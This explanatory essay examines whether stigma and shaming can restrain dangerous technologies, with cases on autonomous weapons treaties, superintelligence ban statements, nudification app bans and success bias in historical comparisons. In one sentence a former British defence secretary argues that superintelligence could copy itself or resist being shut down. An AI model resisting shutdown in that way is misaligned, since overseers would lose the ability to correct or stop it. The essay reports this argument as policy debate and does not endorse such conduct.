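Other experiments found that foreign criticism can work. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested shaming over the Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own targets for cutting emissions. When Americans read that other countries had criticised the United States for failing to meet its commitments, support for meeting them rose. On Snyder's theory, this criticism should provoke less backlash because it concerned a promise the country had made rather than anyone's religion or customs.

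Research on how governments respond to criticism is just as mixed. Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments often improved political rights after other states, the media or human rights groups shamed them. But they rarely stopped killing and torturing people, and some became more violent. She suggested that some governments lacked full control over their security forces, while others held elections to please their critics and used violence to win. Matthew Krain, by contrast, found in 2012 that public condemnation tended to reduce the severity of mass killings already under way.

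These statistics have a selection problem of their own. Critics tend to condemn governments whose behaviour is bad or getting worse, so abuses may continue after the criticism for unrelated reasons. This can make shaming look useless or harmful even when it has prevented something worse. Experiments avoid the problem by randomly choosing who reads the criticism, but they measure opinions rather than what governments do.

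Terman and Erik Voeten compared critics more directly, using the United Nations' regular reviews of every member's human rights record. In these reviews, other governments make recommendations that the state under review can accept or decline. States were gentler with their strategic partners than with other countries. But when partners did criticise, the state under review accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from other governments. Accepting a recommendation is easy and may not lead to any reform, so this is better evidence about whose criticism states accept than about whose criticism changes their behaviour. It does suggest that the governments best placed to shame a country are often the least willing to do so.

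## What have campaigns to stigmatize AI achieved?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction want to give it the kind of stigma that surrounds chemical and nuclear weapons. They disagree about whether to stigmatize the technology, the companies that build it or their employees. Campaigners have been working against autonomous weapons only since 2013, and against the most powerful general-purpose AI systems only since about 2023.

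### The case for a moral backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller set out the strategy in a 2023 essay on how soon companies might build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He argued that the timing depends on staff, money and political permission, which an angry public could take away, as well as on the technical questions that many forecasters focused on. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to outrage people long before any system threatened human survival.

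Miller thought stigma could slow AI research in four ways. Researchers would leave the field because their friends and families were ashamed of them. Investors would avoid AI companies, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons. Suppliers, from chip makers to landlords, would refuse to do business with AI companies. Governments would find it easier to agree on laws because the public would already think the work was wrong and would report people who continued it. Miller considered AI researchers especially vulnerable to stigma because they were used to prestige and could easily find other well-paid jobs.

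In 2023 Miller only predicted a backlash, but by 2025 he was recommending one. He argued that people who say AI companies are endangering everyone's children will seem insincere unless they also condemn those responsible. He wanted campaigners to shame and ostracize the industry's leaders, employees and investors, and then offer to accept back anyone who left the industry and told the public what they had seen.

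Miller's historical examples are mostly successes. He says governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons once people had seen gas used in the First World War, and he mentions human cloning as another technology that stigma stopped. But the rule against submarine attacks on merchant ships also drew on outrage from that war, and it failed. Miller says researchers in stigmatized fields such as the genetics of intelligence have become unusually thick-skinned. If the same happened in AI, stigma might drive out the most scrupulous researchers first and leave the work to those who care least about disapproval.

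Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for a legal ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly more capable than humans in every domain. He compares the threat to nuclear war and thinks it is worse in one respect, since a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He wants Britain to ban developing superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

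Browne appeals to states' self-interest more than to shame. He says no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. But they would first have to believe that nobody can control it. A government that trusts its own companies to manage superintelligence would regard a ban as a sacrifice.

Other people want to stigmatize certain ways of using AI, which is a different aim. In *A case for AI taboos*, Nathan Schneider suggests rules of manners such as not passing on a chatbot's raw output and not giving chatbots human names. Such rules could become widespread without slowing the development of more powerful systems.

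### Would shame cost campaigners their allies?

Readers objected to Miller's arguments in the online forums where he made them. One argued that calling people evil forces onlookers to decide which side is the villain, and damages the standing of both. A movement can withstand this when most people already agree with it, as vegetarians can in parts of India, but a small movement needs its credibility to win converts. The same critic pointed out that the public believes AI is dangerous largely because AI scientists and even company heads say so, and they are among the people Miller wanted to shame.

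The discussion gave some support to this objection. After participants brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, a safety researcher at OpenAI replied that such comparisons were abhorrent and made him not want to talk to the people making them. Others proposed condemning the work without condemning the person, which resembles Snyder's advice to criticise acts rather than communities.

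Miller answered that a decade of friendly dialogue had not slowed the companies. He also thought most people were already worried about AI, so campaigners mainly had to let them know they were the majority. But people can worry about a technology without thinking its developers are wicked, so polls about worry do not show that the public is ready to shun AI developers. Neither side had evidence from a campaign that had tried shunning AI researchers on any scale.

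Another reader objected that no one stood to profit from gas or cloning as much as from AI. Miller replied that AI's benefits are speculative and that a stigma would make people doubt them. That was easier to argue in 2023 than it is now, when many people use AI at work every day.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Autonomous weapons, which opponents call killer robots, can choose and attack targets without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, so it had a gatekeeper's support from the start, which many causes lack. The campaign has won over most governments. Stop Killer Robots reported that in October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and that Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

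The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023. Support rose in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and has stayed high.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The resolutions lost an important supporter when the United States, which had voted for the first two, voted against the third after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Russia and Israel also opposed the third, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolutions also required little of governments. The 2025 one encouraged more discussion and asked governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible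 agreement, with a view to negotiating later.

A vote on nuclear weapons the same day shows how far governments' policies can differ from their votes. The General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had publicly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently accept something like the norm but do not want the Assembly to define it.

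Negotiations on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule had delayed a ban on cluster munitions. In September 2025, 42 countries said that a draft text prepared by the convention's expert group was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

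Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that when the expert group met again that month, diplomats doubted it would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition. But nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, since campaigners cannot identify violators until governments agree on what the weapon is.

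The decisive meeting was the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

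Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposed mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By Thursday evening, every important phrase had an alternative beside it in brackets. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

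Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies gave a similar account. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief calls the result a "significant achievement" but concedes that people could view it pessimistically. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who thought a protocol was still possible and welcomed the short deadline.

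Ninety-eight states are about half of the world's total, well above the one third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms usually reach a tipping point. Supporting a negotiation is easier than accepting a ban, so these states have not all adopted the norm. But with this much support, the campaign's main difficulty now seems to be that the countries that make the weapons do not back it, and the forum lets them block everyone else.

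Supporters could leave the forum, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, and Løvold thinks they now have to. The result might resemble the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which governments negotiated through the General Assembly. That treaty had 74 members by October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might strengthen the stigma against them, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel.

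### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer predicted this trouble in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that it had copied a strategy unsuited to autonomous weapons. Unlike a landmine, which people can photograph, count and destroy, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes through a software update. A ban on a category of weapon is therefore hard to define and harder to verify.

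Rosert and Sauer also criticised the campaign for emphasising the claim that machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. That claim could weaken as the technology improves. They preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommended asking for a rule requiring human control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a type of weapon.

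All three earlier campaigns in the comparison succeeded, so it shows how autonomous weapons differ from the earlier cases but not whether those differences cause campaigns to fail. Many campaigners and governments have since moved towards the comparison's recommendations by proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and require human control over the rest. Russia and the United States still blocked a treaty. Poor strategy may have delayed the campaign, but there is little sign that a better argument would have changed Russia's position.

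Evidence about conduct is harder to find. According to ABC News, activists say that armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, although armies have not deployed them widely. Stigma may partly explain this restraint, or the weapons may not be good enough yet. The evidence about companies is clearer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025.

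### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed, although he had registered a new AI company two weeks earlier.

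Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Their signatures made it respectable to talk about the danger, but also showed that someone could share the fear and keep building the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by people who worried about dangerous AI and thought it better to build it carefully than to leave it to others. People can therefore be alarmed about a technology without being ashamed to build it, and their alarm can even motivate them to build it first.

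Politicians took notice. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November and set up the first government institute to test advanced models. The letters were not the only cause, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. But von der Leyen's use of the same words suggests that the letters had some influence, even though the companies carried on.

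The campaigns' effect on law has been slower and milder. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing for the most expensive models and made developers liable for some catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a weaker law from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to stop development.

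Bareis and colleagues themselves criticize this kind of campaigning. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They think dramatic warnings draw attention and money away from present harms and can also bring venture capital to the people who make them. If so, campaigners who stress how powerful AI will become are partly advertising it. But the review covers academic papers found in September 2024, and it did not measure whether warnings attract investors.

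In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a more demanding statement, whose signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 800 prominent people signed at first, including Browne and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and over 100,000 others signed later. The statement comes closer to Jurkovich's definition of a norm than the 2023 letters, because it specifies an action that developers should not take. But experts disagree about where ordinary progress ends and superintelligence begins, so it is still unclear when a company would have broken the rule. As of December 2026 no major government had adopted the prohibition.

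### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come closest to promising restraint. In September 2023 it published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' dangerous abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors continued. A company can easily withdraw a promise it made alone, because no other company has made a sacrifice in return.

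On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They say more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic was likely to care about the accusation because its reputation depends on its claim to be careful, which gave it more to lose than a company that had never made such a claim.

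The signers objected to different things. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime sceptic of AI catastrophe, also signed. They can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical without agreeing that anyone should stop building powerful AI. The breadth of the coalition made the statement more newsworthy but left it unclear what Anthropic would have to do to restore its reputation.

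The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December. Miller had hoped that investors would shun the company, and they did not. But nobody can tell from the share price whether the statement had a small effect, and it had little time to persuade anyone because it was published only one day before the sale.

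Research on other stigmatized industries suggests what a stronger stigma against AI might do. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable businesses, and that these shares earned higher returns. This implies that disapproval made it more expensive for those companies to raise money. They could still raise it, because less scrupulous investors bought the shares that others avoided.

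### What the public thinks, and what it votes on

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both main parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

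Such answers give campaigners a large potential audience, but they do not amount to a stigma. The pollsters did not ask whether people would refuse to work for an AI company or buy its shares, or would object to their children marrying someone who works for one. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous. A stigma that took hold only in the West would put little social pressure on developers in China.

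Local votes are better evidence that people will act on their dislike. By CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 measures about data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. They sided against the industry in nearly all, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict the construction of data centres, which AI companies need for computing power.

But opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and few seem to have been voting on whether building superintelligence is wrong. A company could answer these complaints by paying for its own power, recycling its water or building somewhere else, without developing AI any more slowly. The votes could still be useful to people who fear superintelligence. Self-interested critics of bombing helped to establish a moral standard in the 1920s, and something similar could happen here if national campaigners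 persuaded local ones that the danger of AI was another reason to object. So far there is little evidence that national campaigners have done this.

### The ban on nudification apps

Campaigners have won clearly in one area. On 2 December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act that entered into force in July 2026.

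The issue had received enormous publicity around New Year 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs posted on his social network, X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. The images made an existing harm vivid to people who had barely thought about it, as press reports had once done with napalm.

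The ban had other advantages that a ban on superintelligence lacks. Its victims can describe what happened to them, and the harm resembles offences that the law already punishes. The United States, for example, had made it a crime in May 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones. Regulators can also say what the banned product does. Hardly any respectable business depends on it and no army wants it, so few governments had a reason to defend it. Superintelligence has no victims yet, no agreed definition and some of the world's richest companies behind it.

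The same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, some of them until August 2028. Governments condemned one use of AI while giving most of the industry more time. This counts against Miller's expectation that disgust at sexual uses would spread to AI research as a whole. Politicians separated the offensive product from the technology behind it, and banning the product may even have made it easier for them to be lenient about the rest.

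It is too early to know whether the ban will change conduct. By Nadelmann's criteria, these apps will be hard to suppress, because anyone with a decent computer can run image software at home. But the victims have strong reasons to complain, and regulators can pressure app stores and payment companies.

### When a government punishes restraint

Governments can also penalise a company for its scruples. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

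The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

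The dispute is some of the best evidence that the norm against autonomous weapons affects conduct, because Anthropic kept to its limits even though doing so hurt the company. But its reasons were only partly moral. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he did not rule them out permanently. Rosert and Sauer warned that this kind of objection would stop applying as the technology improved.

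The designation also changed what other companies could expect. Anthropic lost government business for insisting on limits, while Google seems to have lost little by abandoning its promise about weapons. A company that wants military contracts now has a financial reason to avoid the commitments that campaigners ask for. To outweigh that, campaigners would need employees, customers or investors to penalize companies that break such commitments, as Google's employees briefly did in 2018.

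## How far should success bias lower hopes for stigmatizing dangerous AI development?

People who hope to stigmatize dangerous AI usually argue that stigma restrained other dangerous technologies and can restrain AI too, because AI resembles them in the ways that matter. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, makes a broader version of the argument. It cites American restrictions on nuclear fission, new drugs, housing and hairdressing as proof that governments can hold back almost anything they choose to. Yudkowsky and Soares think many of these restrictions are foolish, so they can't have chosen these examples out of approval. But the examples concern regulation more than stigma; American states license hairdressers, for instance, though hardly anyone thinks cutting hair is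 shameful.

Success bias weakens the claim that stigma restrained other technologies, because a list of successes can show that this has happened but not how often. Even a complete record of past campaigns would not settle the separate question of whether AI resembles those technologies, for example whether it is more like mustard gas or electricity.

### Three technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which people held back from a technology that could have benefited them greatly. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons for AI from these three cases.

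Geoengineering is the closest of the three to what Miller wants for AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries have not tried it because too little research exists to show that it is safe. Research is scarce because most climate scientists oppose it and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. In 2021, the Saami Council and environmental groups objected to a balloon test that Harvard researchers had planned in northern Sweden, although the flight would have released no particles. The researchers postponed the test and never carried it out.

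The stigma around geoengineering depended heavily on a few scientists. Korzekwa reports that after a prominent researcher broke the taboo on discussing it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Companies have also become interested. In 2025 the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop a geoengineering system that it hopes to sell to governments.

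In the other two cases, disapproval worked mainly through regulation. Korzekwa says safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power. Ethics boards have kept challenge trials rare. Researchers ran the first covid trial of this kind only after regulators had approved several vaccines, although earlier trials might have saved many thousands of lives.

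AI Impacts chose these cases by outcome. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to learn when ethical concerns and similar motives can overcome large incentives by "collecting cases where this occurred". The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked promising ones. Its longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, adds airships, nanotechnology, genetically modified crops and others, but every entry is a technology that somebody gave up or avoided. To learn when disapproval overcomes incentives, the project would also need cases in which it failed to. One is in vitro fertilization, which many religious leaders and some scientists condemned in the 1970s and which has since produced more than ten million children.

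The nuclear case includes some failures. Opponents of nuclear power won in Italy but lost in France, and Korzekwa concludes that norms about technology are mostly local. More than 400 reactors operate around the world, so nuclear power has been restrained only in some places. Korzekwa points out that such local success might be useless for AI. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world.

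Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone in these cases was really tempted. Cheaper ways to limit global warming would benefit everybody, and a vaccine maker could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic sooner, so the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies expect to collect much more of the value they create, which makes restraint less likely.

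These problems matter less if the aim is only to show that restraint is possible. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses the same cases as evidence that existing institutions can delay a technology for a long time, and three successes are enough to show this.

### The bomb as a success and as a failure

Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear security, gives a hopeful account in Asterisk magazine. Most forecasters between 1949 and 1964 thought that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build them by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Robichaud credits protection for allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the weapons. He thinks the norm may matter most. But these developed together, and most of the others made the norm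 easier to follow. For example, an ally under American protection gave up less by renouncing nuclear weapons.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, treats the same weapon as a case of failed macrosecuritisation, which means persuading governments that something threatens all of humanity and calls for extraordinary measures. In the 1940s, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defence plans around the bomb and could not easily give it up.

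The article also explains why governments have kept nuclear weapons. Many people believe the weapons make major wars rarer, though the next one would be far worse. Each generation of leaders therefore enjoys most of the benefit and passes most of the risk to later generations. Something similar could happen with AI if each improvement brings a profit and adds only a small risk of catastrophe, because developers would always be tempted to make one more.

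The two accounts are compatible. Non-proliferation kept the bomb from most countries but did not take it from those that already had it. Robichaud notes that when the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The failure to disarm the nuclear powers is the closer precedent for AI, since campaigners mainly want to restrain the companies and countries in the lead. A treaty that let the United States and China continue developing dangerous AI while barring everyone else would resemble the non-proliferation treaty and leave most of the danger in place.

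The article builds on work by Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post that summarises this work, lists ten threats he examined. Four attempts at macrosecuritisation at least partly succeeded: those over the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

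Sears's list is more useful than AI Impacts' because it includes failures, but the 40 percent success rate it implies depends on how cases are classified. The outcome for AI is still open, and global warming and the climate emergency are arguably one case. Biological weapons are a doubtful success, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining the 1972 ban. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, say that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or the climate has succeeded, and complain that scholars neglect the failures. If they are right and biological weapons also count as a failure, the ozone hole is the only success left, and reclassification alone would lower the rate to 10 percent.

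Sears thought the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which argues that macrosecuritisation fails when fear of a rival outweighs fear of the shared threat. According to Sears, which fear is stronger depends on how stable the balance of power is, who influences governments at home and what leaders believe. Campaigners might change leaders' beliefs, but they can do little about the balance of power. If he was right, even a very popular campaign in the West would fail to stop AI development unless China's leaders also came to fear the technology more than they feared the United States.

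### The technologies nobody remembers

Forgotten cases can also make restraint look rarer than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022; also posted as *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint, and lessons for AI*), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that appeared but forget those that nobody built. For example, the American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many need more research.

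One of them shows why this bias does not simply cancel out success bias. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The case would correctly count as a failure in a history of campaigns and as restraint in a history of technology.

Most of Maas's cases provide little evidence about stigma. Governments and companies often gave up a technology because it cost too much or because officials fought among themselves. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure were decisive in only a few cases. Even some of the cultural explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric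 cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much farther.

Nuclear weapons are the only case for which he gives something like a full count. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and ten countries built their own bombs, so more than two thirds of the programmes ended without one. This figure is better than a list of successes because it includes failures of restraint. But it combines the effect of the norm with the effects of cost, alliances and foreign pressure, and it counts decisions by individual countries, so it can't show how likely a worldwide halt would be.

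Maas concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint than they usually are, though in 2022 he did not think restraint was yet the right strategy for AI. He also names conditions that helped restraint in the past but are weak or missing for AI. Some abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn anything, and some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies can sell each new model and use the money to build the next one. Maas also thought AI lacked the public aversion that some of those technologies had faced, but most Americans now say AI is developing too fast.

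### An invented calculation

Forgotten failures can make a new campaign seem much more likely to succeed than the full record suggests. Suppose people remember ten campaigns to stigmatize a dangerous technology, eight of which succeeded. A new campaign might then seem to have an 80 percent chance. If people have forgotten another 40 campaigns, all of which failed, the true record is eight successes in 50, or 16 percent. This is the base rate, the share of comparable attempts that succeeded, before considering the details of the new case.

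The next step is to use Bayes' rule to adjust for what makes AI different. Suppose a target with AI's features is half as common among successful campaigns as among failed ones. The eight successes then count as four against the 42 failures, so the chance of success is four in 46, or about 9 percent. If such targets are instead three times as common among successes, the eight count as 24, and the chance is 24 in 66, or about 36 percent.

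The last row of the table adds ten forgotten successes, of the kind Maas has in mind.

| Record (all numbers invented) | Base rate | If AI's features are half as common among successes | If they are three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes in 10 remembered campaigns | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| With 40 forgotten failures | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| With 10 forgotten successes as well | 30% | 18% | 56% |

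Someone who relied on the remembered campaigns would expect efforts to stigmatize dangerous AI development to succeed, but including the forgotten failures would reverse that forecast, however easy or difficult a target they judged AI to be.

Nobody knows any of the real inputs. There is no complete list of campaigns against dangerous technologies, so the number of forgotten failures could be ten or 150. Ten would make the base rate 40 percent, and 150 would make it 5 percent. The base rate also depends on what counts as success, because campaigners get treaties more often than they end a practice. To find out how common AI's features are among successes and failures, researchers would have to compare dozens of each.

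Some of the evidence is also easy to count twice. For example, a very profitable technology usually attracts many producers, so someone who lowers the estimate once for high profits and again for many producers will probably lower it too far.

To go from a base rate of 16 percent down to 1 percent, pessimists would also have to show that AI's features are about 19 times as common among failed campaigns as among successful ones. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from success bias alone.

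### How AI compares with earlier targets

The comparisons of past campaigns suggest that several features make a practice easier or harder to stop. The table gives an example of each kind, though most of these practices were easy in some respects and hard in others.

| Feature | Helped campaigners | Hindered campaigners | Dangerous AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | No agreed line |
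| Visible victims | Napalm | Cluster munitions in the 1970s | None yet from superintelligence |
| Military value | Gas | Submarines | High |
| Commercial value | Landmines | Alcohol | Very high |
| Ease of concealment | Piracy | Drugs | Large sites are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Number of producers | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Drugs | Few for the most advanced systems |
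| Culture of those who must comply | Armies that disliked gas | The German submarine service | Companies founded to build advanced AI |

The lack of a clear definition of dangerous AI development is a serious weakness. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that arms control is more likely to work when the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, and that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because AI has so many uses. Korzekwa points out that anyone can soon tell when a company is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre training a powerful AI may look just like one updating a search engine. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* added that regulators would have to control a research process as well as a finished product, as they do with drugs.

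A narrower rule would be easier to define. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests leaving today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone and restricting only the development of more capable systems. Robichaud suggests that governments could control computing power much as they control enriched uranium, since the most advanced systems need large clusters of expensive chips. They could set a limit even if nobody could define superintelligence, but they would have to keep lowering it as researchers found ways to train equally capable systems with fewer chips.

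The large sites are also harder to conceal, though inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Governments have little experience of such inspections outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War that required verification. One covers chemical weapons, and the other covered conventional forces in Europe until its members abandoned it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with biological weapons, whose treaty has no inspection system.

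Visible victims may matter less than the history of weapons suggests. The nuclear taboo developed only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Robichaud compared AI in 2023 with nuclear physics in the 1930s, when anyone who predicted a city-destroying bomb risked sounding like a crank. But European governments had almost stopped approving genetically modified crops by 1999, although there had been no known disaster. However, Europeans gave up little because they had plenty of other food, and farmers in the Americas still planted the crops widely.

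A disaster might not help either. Korzekwa notes that the Chernobyl accident was a good reason to design reactors more carefully, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. An AI accident could just as easily lead only to a ban on the product involved, as the nudification scandal did.

The commercial incentives have grown greatly since 2023, when Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at about $100 billion. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about four fifths of that amount in a single share sale.

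Legro's finding that a military's own culture mattered more than the clarity of a rule is also discouraging, because the companies that would have to comply exist to build advanced AI. Korzekwa doubts that disapproval could work in AI as it did in geoengineering, because many people have already invested their careers in AI. Geoengineering researchers were a small group in a field that mostly disapproved of their work. AI companies employ people who worry about the risks, and some of them might refuse particular projects. But the same worry led some people to found AI companies.

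The campaigners' strongest advantage is that only a few companies train the most advanced AI systems. Nearly all are in the United States and China, and they depend on a handful of chip makers. A campaign that changed the policy of those two governments could restrain most of these companies. Still, AI seems a harder target than landmines or gas, so its features should probably lower the estimate of success below the base rate. The size of that reduction is uncertain, because scholars identified many of the relevant features by looking back at a few famous cases whose outcomes they already knew.

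### Is a small chance enough?

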